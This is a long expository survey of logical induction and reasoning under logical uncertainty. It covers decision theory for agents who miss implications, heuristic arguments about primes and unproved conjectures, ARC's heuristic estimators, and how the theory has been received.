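A trader in logical induction may take n^10,000 steps on day n, which on day 2 is a number with 3,011 digits. The inductor has to resist traders that no physical computer could run, so the criterion is stricter than a reader might expect from the word "efficient". Polynomial time is still convenient for proving theorems, because the trader in a proof often runs a program that generates sentences and then does some bookkeeping, and the whole procedure remains polynomial.

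The reasoner isn't restricted to polynomial time, and over a theory like Peano arithmetic no logical inductor can run that fast. Suppose a program could calculate the prices for day n in time polynomial in n. Let χ_n be the paradoxical sentence "the price of χ_n on day n is below 50 cents". A trader could run the same program before submitting its order, determine whether χ_n is true, and buy one share if it is or sell one if it isn't. It would gain at least 50 cents once the deductive process settled the sentence. By waiting for each bet to settle before making another, it would never risk more than 50 cents of its original money, and its gains would grow without limit. The trader's orders satisfy the rule that orders must vary continuously with prices, because each is a fixed order to buy or sell one share.

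So a reasoner with the same computing limits as the traders can't have a duty to meet the criterion. Cherniak holds that we can't require people to make inferences that aren't feasible for them, and by that principle a polynomial-time reasoner does nothing wrong by failing to be a logical inductor. We could choose weaker traders to suit a slower reasoner, but if they had time to run the reasoner's own program, they could beat it in the same way.

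Logical induction is still a theory of feasible reasoning in one respect, because a reasoner can satisfy it without finding patterns that no polynomial-time trader could exploit. If remote digits of pi look random to every such trader, the reasoner can give each possible value a credence of 1/10 and doesn't have to calculate the digits before their values appear as theorems. But the reasoner must eventually learn every pattern that a trader could exploit, including useless ones like the truth of "p and p", "(p and p) and p" and so on for a theorem p. Cherniak's pragmatic standard, by contrast, requires only inferences that seem useful.

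The two theories also differ in what they require a reasoner to do within its lifetime. Cherniak rejected the assent theory because it would allow someone to believe anything and infer nothing, so we couldn't use their beliefs to predict what they would do. The logical induction criterion has the same defect over any fixed number of days, because it allows any prices during that time. A market could price "the dam will break" at zero for a century, even with both premises on its list of theorems, and still be a logical inductor.

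## Economics: choice by agents who miss implications

Cherniak wanted to predict what people will do from what they believe. Economists usually do the reverse and infer what people believe and want from what they choose. Most of them use Savage's theory, which can't describe a choice by someone who has missed an implication. Cozic (2005), in *Impossible states at work*, points out that models of choice inherit this problem from the models of belief they build on.

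### Two descriptions of one act

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, imagines offering someone either $100 or a box. The person reads on a blackboard that the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is a 1 and holds $200 otherwise. Suppose the digit isn't a 1. Someone with credence 1/10 that it is would expect $180 from the box on average, but might still take the $100 out of caution.

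The digit is the same in every possible state, so the box pays $200 in all of them. Savage's theory defines an act by its outcome in each state, so his agent must value the box the same as a gift of $200. Under the theory, the cautious person's choice therefore amounts to preferring $100 to $200.

We could add states where the digit is a 1 and leave the rest of Savage's theory unchanged. Lipman objects that this would vastly enlarge the agent's task, which is to rank every assignment of outcomes to states. If every combination of the first 10,000 digits counted as a state, there would be 10^10,000 states in place of one. Savage's axioms also cover what the agent would prefer after learning any fact expressible in terms of the states. With impossible states, this includes learning that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b $10 more than c, and c $10 more than a, and it is hard to say what anyone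 should prefer after learning that.

Lipman instead starts with only the possible states and observes what the agent prefers after receiving each piece of information. If two pieces are logically equivalent but lead to different preferences, he adds an impossible state where one is true and the other false.

For example, suppose a jar holds either 37 or 41 coins, and an agent can take $60 or a bet that pays $100 if there are 37. Told that there are 37 coins, the agent takes the bet. Told that the number of coins times 43 is 1,591, the agent takes the $60. Since 37 × 43 = 1,591 and 41 × 43 = 1,763, both pieces of information leave the same possible state, so ordinary expected utility can't produce both choices. One extra state is enough to represent them:

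| State | Is it possible? | Probability | Bet pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 coins, and 37 × 43 = 1,591 | Yes | 0.3 | $100 |
| 41 coins, and 41 × 43 = 1,763 | Yes | 0.4 | $0 |
| 41 coins, and 41 × 43 = 1,591 | No | 0.3 | $0 |

Being told the product rules out only the second row. The other two rows are equally likely, so the bet is worth $50 and the agent prefers the $60. Being told that there are 37 coins leaves only the first row, and the bet is worth $100. In general, the agent prefers f to g after learning I if and only if

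E[u(f) given I] > E[u(g) given I],

where u is the agent's utility and the averages cover all the states, possible or not, where I is true. Lipman requires the possible states among them to have positive total probability (unless I leaves the agent indifferent between all options). Without this rule, he notes, almost any preferences would fit.

Lipman proves which preferences have such a representation. Apart from mild technical conditions, the main requirement concerns what the agent learns from each piece of information. The agent counts as learning B from A if A implies B and hearing B as well as A would change none of its preferences. If it learns B from A, and C from B, it must also learn C from A. This excludes an agent that has time for only one step of inference, as Lipman acknowledges. If the agent learns both B and C from A, it must also learn their conjunction from A, so the model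 also excludes someone who draws two conclusions but can't combine them. Both restrictions follow from describing the agent with a single set of states, which also caused Elga and Rayo's problem with small steps.

The model is otherwise very permissive. Different sets of impossible states can fit the same preferences, and the agent can expect an option to yield anything in them. Lipman suggests that the model could still help explain simple contracts. A contract that gives a cautious person the same income in every possible state insures them perfectly, but it may look risky if they can't work out what its clauses imply.

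### Deciding how to decide

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, takes up the regress in Hacking's example, where the man needed a calculation to find out whether to calculate. An agent can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is composite and nothing if it is prime. It could test the number first, but it may not know which test is quickest or whether its calculator can handle a number that long. It could buy a book of algorithms, but it would first have to decide whether the book is worth the price. If the agent can't be sure of choosing the best action, it seems inconsistent to assume that it chooses the best procedure for choosing an action.

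Lipman treats the regress as a problem for the economist who builds the model, not for the agent. He asks for a model that includes the agent's uncertainty about every option and counts every way of reducing that uncertainty as a further option. We can try to build it in levels. Level 0 contains the actions, level 1 adds procedures for choosing an action, level 2 adds procedures for choosing among those procedures, and so on.

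All the finite levels together are usually still not enough. A procedure could use the first level for one calculation, the second for the next, and so on without end, so that it belongs to no finite level. Lipman therefore adds a level above all the finite ones, then more levels above that. He proves that new options eventually stop appearing, as long as there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single calculation can reveal. The agent then takes the option that looks best to it.

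Lipman's result shows that a theory of costly thinking can avoid the paradox Savage feared. It doesn't help Hacking's man decide whether to pay for a seventh step. In the finished model he does whatever seems best to him, and Lipman accepts that he may be seriously wrong about what is best.

### Learning without new facts

Lipman's models can represent any missed implication, but they don't explain why people miss some implications and notice others. *Fact-Free Learning* (Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) offers a partial explanation. In its example, Ann thinks that Russia might start a war against a Western country. Bob asks her to name wars between two democracies. She suggests England and the United States in 1812, he sets colonial wars aside, and she can think of no others. She then concludes that Russia may be less dangerous than she thought. Bob has told her nothing about any war,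 and a perfectly rational Bayesian in her place wouldn't have changed her mind.

Ann had never sorted wars by type of government. But people can miss a pattern even when they have thought of all the relevant variables, because there are so many combinations to try. Suppose an economist has 100 variables that might explain why some countries grow faster than others and wants to find the 13 that together explain it best. There are about 7 × 10^15 sets of 13, and a computer that ran ten million regressions a second would need more than 22 years to try them all.

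Cleverer methods are unlikely to remove the difficulty, as Aragones and colleagues show. They judge a set of variables by R², the share of the variation in the data that a linear formula in those variables accounts for. They prove that for any positive target, such as 0.8, deciding whether some k of the variables reach it is NP-complete.

The proof converts another NP-complete problem into a regression. The problem is to decide, given a set and some of its subsets, whether some of those subsets together contain every element exactly once. For the set {1, 2, 3, 4} and the subsets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, the answer is yes, because {1, 2} and {3, 4} do. The regression has a row of data for each element and a variable for each subset, which equals 1 in the rows of that subset's elements and 0 elsewhere. The quantity to predict is 1 in every row. The variables for {1, 2} and {3, 4} add up to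 1 in every row, so they predict it perfectly, while those for {1, 2} and {2, 3} add up to 2 in the second row and 0 in the fourth. Extra rows and variables prevent fractional weights. A fast method for finding the best predictors would therefore also solve the subset problem quickly.

This result concerns the worst case and depends on the number of predictors being free to grow. Finding the best two of 100 variables takes only 4,950 regressions. Aragones and colleagues also leave open whether a fast method could get close to the best R². Still, the result fits Ann's experience well, because such a pattern is hard to find but easy to check once somebody points it out. It also explains how two people can share all their facts and still disagree. If each tries to improve a favourite explanation by changing one or two variables at a time, they may get stuck on different explanations.

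### Programs as objects of choice

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) replace the usual objects of choice with short programs, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy 100 shares of IBM, else buy 100 shares of Google". The condition after "if" is a sentence, so two programs can differ even when their conditions describe the same event.

They apply this to a well-known experiment on the treatment of lung cancer. The experimenters told one group how many of 100 patients survive each treatment:

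| | Survive treatment | Alive after one year | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

They gave another group the same figures expressed as deaths, so that 90 survivors became 10 deaths. 18% of the first group and 44% of the second chose radiation. In the model, "90 live" and "10 die" are separate atomic sentences, much like Garber's sentences about implication. The model explicitly lists each person's theory of the world, and a person treats the two sentences as equivalent only if that theory includes the equivalence.

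States, outcomes, probabilities and utilities all come from the person's preferences among programs. The main condition on those preferences is a cancellation axiom. It applies, for example, to the programs "if t then a else b" and "if t then b else a". Whether or not t is true, one leads to a and the other to b, so together they are equivalent to a and b. Someone who finds the first program at least as good as a must therefore find b at least as good as the second program.

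The axiom still requires some logical omniscience. A person must be indifferent between programs that are equivalent under propositional logic and their own theory, so the student with the unfinished truth table would have to treat "if Peirce's law then a else b" as the same choice as a. Blume and colleagues also give a version with impossible states for people who reason less well.

Their examples also show how little we can learn about a person's beliefs from a few choices. Suppose someone ranks a first, "if t then a else b" second, "if t then b else a" third and b last. We can infer that they think t is more likely than not, but a probability of 51% fits this ranking as well as one of 99%.

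In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) describe actions by sentences, such as "make the minimum wage $15". That sentence leaves open whether businesses would close or jobs would disappear, so Bjorndahl and Halpern infer from the agent's preferences what else the agent expects to change. In their model, an agent can value two equivalent descriptions of the same policy differently.

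### When computation affects the payoff

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass extended game theory to games in which each player chooses a program to play for them, and the payoff can depend on the resources the program uses as well as on the moves. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose that choosing at random reduces a player's payoff slightly more than playing a fixed move does. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as a random choice before this reduction, and better after it, so nobody randomises. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by switching. The game then has no equilibrium, although John Nash proved that every finite game has one when computation doesn't affect payoffs.

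In 2022 the economist Modibo Camara studied agents that maximise expected utility but can make only choices computable in polynomial time. He showed that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, such an agent must behave as though it split large decisions into smaller ones and made them separately. Agents with limited computing power can sometimes do better with rules of thumb that violate the expected-utility axioms, so they may have good reason not to look rational in Savage's sense.

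### Hypotheses that bid for control

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that an agent can't choose well just by using logical induction's prices as probabilities and maximizing expected utility, because it has to judge what would happen if it took options that it doesn't take. If the market underprices an option and the agent therefore never takes it, no bet on what the option would have yielded can settle, and traders can't correct the price. Occasional random choices would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on them. They instead apply the idea of logical induction directly to choices.

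In their setting, an agent faces a new set of options each day, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also estimates what its choice will earn. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option each day and promises a reward for taking it. Write e_t for the agent's estimate on day t, h_t for the hypothesis's promise and r_t for the reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

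1. The average of e_t − r_t eventually stays below every positive margin, so the agent doesn't keep overestimating its rewards.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than e_t on infinitely many days, the agent must keep testing it by taking the options it recommends. Over those tests, the sum of r_t − h_t must fall without limit on the days when the agent rejects the hypothesis's promise.

The agent may therefore ignore a hypothesis that promises more only if the hypothesis keeps breaking its promises.

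Suppose that each day the agent can take a sure amount or bet on a new, distant binary digit of pi, which pays $1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly that amount. This promise is always kept, so the agent's estimate of its earnings must eventually be at least the sure amount. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 49 cents. If the digits are pseudorandom, the bet earns 50 cents on average, so the estimate must also eventually be at least 49 cents. The same argument works for any promise below 50 cents. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, its average earnings must match these estimates. It must therefore nearly always bet when the sure amount is below 50 cents and decline when it is above.

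Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an efficient program can identify an option worth at least L_t in each round t, then an agent that meets their criterion will, in the limit, earn an average reward of at least the average of L_t. This holds even when the environment predicts the agent. In one of their examples, the first option pays 50 cents, and the second pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the first and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that maximised its reward would know its own choice in advance and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets their criterion learns to take the 50 cents almost every time.

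An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises or its balance, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small daily allowance, for example 1/(t·i²) dollars on day t for hypothesis i. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so even one with a terrible record eventually gets another chance.

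The first hypothesis receives about $14.40 over the first million days. Suppose it promises 90 cents for betting on the digits of pi, while a rival with enough money always bids 60 cents for a sure 60 cents. Each time the first hypothesis outbids the rival, it pays at least 60 cents and gets back 50 on average. It therefore loses at least 10 cents on average each time, so it can control the choice on only about 144 of those days on average. All the hypotheses together receive less than $24 over the same period, which limits the agent's total overestimate to less than a hundredth of a cent per day.

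The same allowances can also hold back good hypotheses. If the tenth hypothesis could reliably deliver 60 cents but a rival bids 50, the tenth needs more than 50 cents in its account to win. With these allowances, accumulating that much takes more than 10^21 days, which the criterion permits because it sets no deadline. Allowances of 1/(√t·i²) would cut the wait to under a thousand days, but would raise the limit on the average overestimate over a million days to about a third of a cent.

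The auction takes much less computation than the logical induction algorithm because it doesn't search for prices. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, but it can't run in the same amount, for much the same reason that a logical inductor can't run in polynomial time. If it could, a hypothesis could run the agent's own program, recommend an option other than the one the agent chooses and promise $1 for it, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

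The criterion is also based only on today's reward, so an agent can satisfy it while taking 60 cents today even if this forfeits all later rewards. In games, it permits a wide range of behaviour. For example, two such agents can learn either to cooperate or to betray each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each would earn more in any single round by betraying the other.

### Paying for the right calculations

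Logical inductors don't meet desideratum 15, which is that a reasoner should direct its effort at the claims needed for a decision. The auction doesn't fully meet it either, because it runs every active hypothesis each day, no matter how little is at stake.

However, it can learn whether a separate calculation is worth buying. Suppose Hacking's man faces a new pair of products each day, and his credences match how often each answer is right. Guessing earns 80 cents on average, while paying $1.50 for six steps before answering nets 90 cents. If he treats these as two options and scales the amounts to lie between 0 and 1, the criterion requires him to average at least 90 cents in the long run. He avoids the regress because he learns what the calculation earns by trying it, without first working out whether to do it. But this takes a long series of similar decisions, and Savage asked about a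 single bet.

The economists' models do apply to single decisions, but mostly as descriptions of behaviour. Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, distinguish work on how a rational person should choose from work that aims to summarise or predict what people do. Lipman's agent can make almost any error, which is an advantage for the second purpose. An agent that faced a new jar of coins every day and never did the division would still fit the model.

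A logical inductor would eventually price such sums correctly, but its prices alone don't determine what to choose. An agent that meets the criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues learns to choose well, but it estimates only the reward for the option it takes and has no credences about whether a conjecture is true. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also make an agent's judgments coherent in the way a logical inductor's prices are.

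## How mathematicians judge unproved claims

Mathematicians also have to decide which questions to work on. To prove that P implies Q, for example, a mathematician often looks for a statement R that follows from P and implies Q. There may be several candidates for R, some of them false, and each might take months to investigate. Gowers (2023) argues in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* that judging how likely such statements are to be true is therefore a basic part of research. These judgments are useful test cases for theories of logical uncertainty, because mathematicians often give their reasons and a later proof sometimes settles whether the statement is true.

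### Pólya's patterns

In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), the mathematician George Pólya collected patterns of inference that fall short of proof. Suppose a conjecture A implies B, and B turns out to be true. A then becomes much more credible if B was very improbable in itself, but only a little more credible if B was already quite probable. A also becomes more credible when an analogous statement turns out to be true.

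Gowers derives the first two patterns from Bayes' theorem. Since A implies B,

P(A given B) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B given not-A) × P(not-A)].

Suppose A implies B, and A starts with a probability of 50%. If B had only a 1% chance of being true if A were false, learning B raises the probability of A to 99%. If that chance was 90%, the probability of A rises only to about 53%. For example, Goldbach's conjecture implies that 10,000,000 is the sum of two primes. Confirming this might impress someone who thinks large primes are rare. But someone who knows that there are more than 600,000 primes below 10,000,000 would expect it even if the conjecture were false, and so learns almost nothing about the conjecture.

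Pólya thought that reasonable people should agree on the direction of such changes, but not necessarily on their size. The formula also needs a reasoner who isn't logically omniscient, since a coherent reasoner would already be certain of B.

I. J. Good later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone. One of his main examples was chess. The rules determine the result of perfect play from any position, but a player's probability of winning changes as the player looks further ahead.

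Gowers adds 1,000,000 to the number formed by the 201st to 205th digits of 2^1200. About 7% of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, so before looking he gives the result a 7% chance of being prime. The result is 1,006,441, which is prime, and the probability jumps to 100%. He defends the 7% by arguing that he could have picked the digits in many similar ways, none with any apparent connection to primes. If he had used the last five digits, the result would have been even, and 7% would have been a mistake.

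### Predicting the number of twin primes

By the prime number theorem, about one in ln t of the numbers near t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. About one in 7 is prime near a thousand, and one in 14 near a million. In 1936 the mathematician Harald Cramér studied a random model of the primes that includes each number t with probability 1/ln t, independently of the others.

In this model, t and t + 2 are both prime with probability 1/(ln t)². Adding up these probabilities for t from 2 to a million gives

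∫ dt/(ln t)² ≈ 6,247

pairs of twin primes. The actual number is 8,169, so the prediction is too low by almost a quarter.

The error comes from treating t and t + 2 as independent. Both are odd half the time, whereas two independent numbers are both odd only a quarter of the time, so we should double the estimate. Division by 3 has the opposite effect. Neither t nor t + 2 is a multiple of 3 only when t leaves remainder 2, which happens a third of the time. For independent numbers the chance would be (2/3)² = 4/9, so we multiply by 3/4. For any odd prime p, the factor is

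(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)².

| Divisors corrected for | Total factor | Predicted pairs below a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6,247 |
| 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 9,370 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 1.406 | 8,785 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 1.367 | 8,541 |
| All primes | 1.320 | 8,248 |

The final prediction of 8,248 is 79 too high, or about 1%. Even if twin primes appeared at random at the predicted rate, the count would typically differ from the prediction by about 90, the square root of 8,248. (A common shortcut applies the density at a million to all smaller numbers, and predicts only 6,917.) The predicted number of pairs increases without limit as the range grows, so the model implies there are infinitely many twin primes.

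The same method predicts the number of ways to write a large even number as a sum of two primes. For example, multiples of 3 should have about twice as many ways as other even numbers. Gowers thinks the predictions match the tables so closely that they leave "virtually no room for doubt" about Goldbach's conjecture. This is Pólya's first pattern, because such precise predictions would be unlikely to succeed if the random model were badly wrong.

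### Where the random model fails

Without corrections, the model would also predict about 6,247 pairs of consecutive numbers below a million that are both prime. There is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The correction for the divisor 2 reduces this estimate to zero.

Helmut Maier found a less obvious failure of Cramér's model in 1985. In the model, a stretch of (ln x)³ numbers near x should contain about (ln x)² primes, with a percentage error that shrinks towards zero as x grows. Maier proved that this is false for the actual primes. However large x gets, some stretches have too many primes by at least a fixed percentage, and others have too few.

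Small divisors are again the cause. Suppose we multiply together all the primes below a million and look at the 10^12 numbers that follow some multiple of this product. The number j places after the multiple has a prime factor below a million exactly when j does. Every j up to 10^12 has such a factor unless it is 1 or a prime above a million, so a prime could be in only about 37.6 billion of these places. An average stretch of this length has about 40.6 billion such places. Maier showed that irregularities of this kind affect the primes themselves.

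In 1995, Andrew Granville proposed a revised model that first removes the multiples of small primes, up to a limit that grows roughly like ln x, and then chooses at random only from the remaining numbers. This reproduces the irregularities. Cramér's model also implies that the largest gaps between primes near x are about (ln x)², while Granville's implies that some are at least 1.12 times as long.

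In each case, mathematicians found a connection that the model had left out, added it and kept the rest. They have no general rule for deciding when they have added enough. They also can't allow any proven fact about the primes into the model, because someone could make it predict almost anything by choosing the facts selectively.

### Formalising the presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ask whether one could turn this kind of reasoning into a precise system, as logicians did with proof. The main rule of such reasoning is to estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B) if nothing is known about how A and B are related, and to revise the estimate if someone finds a connection. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao, who called this rule the "basic heuristic" in 2012.

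They apply it to Fermat's last theorem, starting with the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ in positive whole numbers. If b is at most a, the left side lies between a⁴ and 2a⁴. In that range there are a numbers of the form a⁴ + b⁴ and about 0.19a fourth powers. If the two kinds of number are independent, the expected number of matches is

a × 0.19a / a⁴ = 0.19/a².

Combining the chances for all values of a, with exact counts of fourth powers, gives a 2.8% chance that the equation has a solution. Christiano and colleagues then revise this step by step:

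| Consideration | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| Independence alone | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by a whole number gives another, so only solutions without common factors count | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common near a⁴ than near 2a⁴ | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

The second row takes one calculation. The only fourth power between 6⁴ = 1,296 and twice that number is 7⁴ = 2,401, and the difference, 1,105, is not a fourth power. Checking a modest number of other small cases reduces the chance of a solution to about 0.01%.

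The method fails for cubes. It predicts about one solution with numbers up to 100, two up to 10,000, three up to a million, and so on, which gives a 100% chance that a solution exists, but there are none. The solutions for different values of a are far from independent, because a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way.

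But the heuristic can be right when it predicts that solutions are very rare. It predicts that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has infinitely many solutions in positive integers, spaced very far apart. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that there are none, and Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988. In the smallest solution, d is 422,481.

Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes a claim and a set of arguments and returns a probability. They call it a heuristic estimator. A proof checker gives no information about a claim until it receives a valid proof, but an estimator would always give a best guess. It should respect proofs, ignore irrelevant or repeated arguments, and presume independence unless given a reason not to. They listed six such conditions and knew of no estimator that met them all. Their own candidate tracks chosen correlations through a calculation, but it often gives "probabilities"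 below 0 or above 1.

Christiano and colleagues think logical induction doesn't solve this problem. A logical inductor wouldn't automatically raise its credence in the twin prime conjecture when it encountered the argument from the random model, but it would eventually learn to trust such arguments after they had made good predictions. They think mathematicians have already learned to trust these arguments in the same way, and they want to know the rules of this reasoning.

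### Work on estimators since 2022

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further condition, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Logical inductors have a similar property in the limit, since they don't expect their prices to move in a particular direction.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that hopes to use such methods to find out how often an AI system would behave dangerously. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a narrower goal, adopted in 2025, of estimating a neural network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling. If a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10^−18. Estimating this directly by sampling would take about 10^18 trials. Someone who knew about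 the three failures could estimate each one separately, using about three million trials in total, and multiply the results.

ARC also wants these estimates to be deductive. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a program's average output is 0, but the program outputs 1 on each of the first hundred inputs we try. Sampling suggests an average of 1, but ARC's ideal estimator would return 100/2^n for a program with n-bit inputs, because it has no argument that connects those hundred inputs with the rest. A logical inductor, by contrast, can learn that a program always outputs 1 from its outputs alone, long before anyone finds the reason.

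In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) improved the candidate estimator from 2022 and applied it to neural networks with random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the improved estimator beat sampling at a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They also proved that it beats sampling on wide enough networks of a fixed depth, for a class of simple activation functions. This is good evidence that the presumption of independence can work as a precise algorithm, but random networks are a much easier subject than number theory because their unexpected correlations are mostly small. In number theory, a single identity was enough to overturn the estimate for cubes.

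### Can evidence without proof justify belief?

Philosophers disagree about how much such evidence can establish. James Franklin argued in 1987 that evidence can objectively support a conjecture, as it can a scientific hypothesis, and that calling this support subjective or merely a guide to research isn't enough. Alexander Paseau went further in 2015, arguing that evidence without proof can be strong enough for someone to know a statement is true, though mathematicians usually say that such knowledge requires a proof.

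Alan Baker is more sceptical about checking examples. By the time Gowers wrote, computers had verified Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10^18, but Baker thinks such checks should add little to our confidence. He argues that all the numbers checked are "minuscule", since almost all numbers are larger, and that the checked numbers may not be typical. Gowers replies that how much the checks should count depends on the problem, and on whether we have some reason to expect large numbers to behave differently.

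For example, e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, so someone who stopped after twelve decimal places might take it for a whole number. Number theory explains both why the run of nines appears and why it stops. Gowers is still confident that every digit appears equally often in pi in the long run, because any bias would need a reason, and almost all the reasons he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits. He calls the general idea the no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. He restricts it to natural statements, since anyone can construct an artificial formula that follows a pattern for a long time and then breaks it.

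Kenny Easwaran asks why mathematicians refuse to accept some very strong evidence as proof. A composite number is probably less likely to pass twenty rounds of Rabin's test for primes than many long proofs are to contain a mistake. In 2009 Easwaran defended the mathematicians by pointing out that an expert can be convinced by a proof just by reading it. A reader of the test results also has to trust that the tester chose the numbers at random, rather than picking ones that would let a composite number pass.

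These positions conflict less than they seem to. Easwaran explains what mathematicians should accept as a proof, and someone who agrees with him can still give Goldbach's conjecture a credence of 99.9%. Baker's objection matters more for credences, because it concerns how far the evidence should move them.

### Two conjectures settled in 2026

Garrabrant and colleagues begin their 2016 paper with the Riemann hypothesis and the twin prime conjecture as examples of conjectures with "quite a bit of evidence". The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. It is equivalent to the claim that the number of primes stays about as close to its predicted value as it would in the random model.

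Experts differed about the Riemann hypothesis. According to Gowers, Enrico Bombieri and Peter Sarnak believed it. Bombieri pointed out that similar statements about other zeta functions were already theorems, and Sarnak noted that mathematicians had since proved many of its consequences without assuming it. Andrew Odlyzko remained agnostic, although he had computed 175 million consecutive zeros in a remote region without finding an exception. He thought the zeta function approaches its long-run behaviour so slowly that even these zeros might not be typical. Gowers himself, "very much as a non-expert", gave the hypothesis at least a 90% chance.

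In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the AI model Claude, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Under the squared penalty that Pettigrew uses, a 90% credence in the hypothesis gets a penalty of 0.01, and an agnostic 50% gets 0.25. But a single result can't show that Odlyzko was wrong to be cautious. People were worse at predicting the date. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

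Polytopes generalise polygons and cubes to any number of dimensions. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that we can always get from one corner of a polytope to another along its edges in a number of steps limited by a fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and flat sides. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. OpenAI released a disproof in November 2026. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers had expected the conjecture to be true and others false, but "most would not wager on either option".

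Their caution seems reasonable in hindsight. Huiberts reports an AI's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. No search through examples could have reached a polytope that large, which is the situation that worries Baker.

Two conjectures are far too few to tell whether mathematicians are calibrated. Famous conjectures may also be unrepresentative, and Pak's *What if they are all wrong?* (2020) suggests that the conjectures mathematicians make reflect their biases as well as their experience. A better test would use a long list of problems with credences recorded in advance. Christiano and colleagues took a step towards such a test by sampling from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, though they warn that their judgment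 of what is convincing may have been biased.

### Stated arguments and market prices

A mathematician who believes there are infinitely many twin primes can explain that the belief depends on t and t + 2 having no important connection except through small divisors. If someone finds another connection, the mathematician knows which step of the argument to change. A logical inductor might assign the same conjecture a probability of 0.97, but that number combines the orders of many traders and comes with no argument that anyone could inspect or correct.

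Some of those traders may use the random model. Each day, one might use it to predict the number of twin primes in a new range, then buy the claim that the true number is within 1% of the prediction. If these claims are all true, the market must eventually price them near $1 on the day they appear, even for ranges too large for anyone to search. Where the model gives only frequencies, market prices can come to match those too, provided that no efficient method predicts the individual cases better.

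However, the market will never become certain of the full conjecture if Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes it. The random model gives 100%, but Christiano and colleagues point out that this figure leaves out the chance that someone will find an overlooked connection, as happened with cubes. To include that chance, a mathematician would need to know how often such heuristic arguments turn out wrong. A logical inductor could learn this frequency from a long series of settled conjectures, but mathematicians have kept few records to calculate it from.

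## How logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have received logical induction

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues hoped other fields would soon adopt logical inductors. They thought game theorists, economists and people who model artificial reasoners could already use them as a "drop-in replacement" for logically omniscient reasoners. Since then, computer scientists and AI safety researchers have extended the theory and criticised it in some detail. Several philosophers who wrote about logical omniscience in the same period don't mention logical induction.

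### Publication and early interest

A shorter, peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in 2017 at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), a conference series that Halpern founded in 1986 for computer scientists, economists, logicians and philosophers. It was a natural venue because many people who attend it work on logical omniscience. The shorter version had no space for proofs, so anyone who wants to check a theorem needs the 2016 manuscript, which is more than a hundred pages long.

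Oesterheld and colleagues presented their theory of decision-making at the same conference in 2023. They had to replace the market's prices with hypotheses that bid for control, so logical inductors could not be used in decision theory without some changes.

AI safety groups took an interest early. In February 2018, Adrià Garriga Alonso gave a talk at Cambridge University's engineering department on the work of Garrabrant and colleagues, as part of a seminar series called Engineering Safe AI. The talk covered the construction and what it might contribute to aligning AI systems with human values.

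### A philosopher asks about analogy

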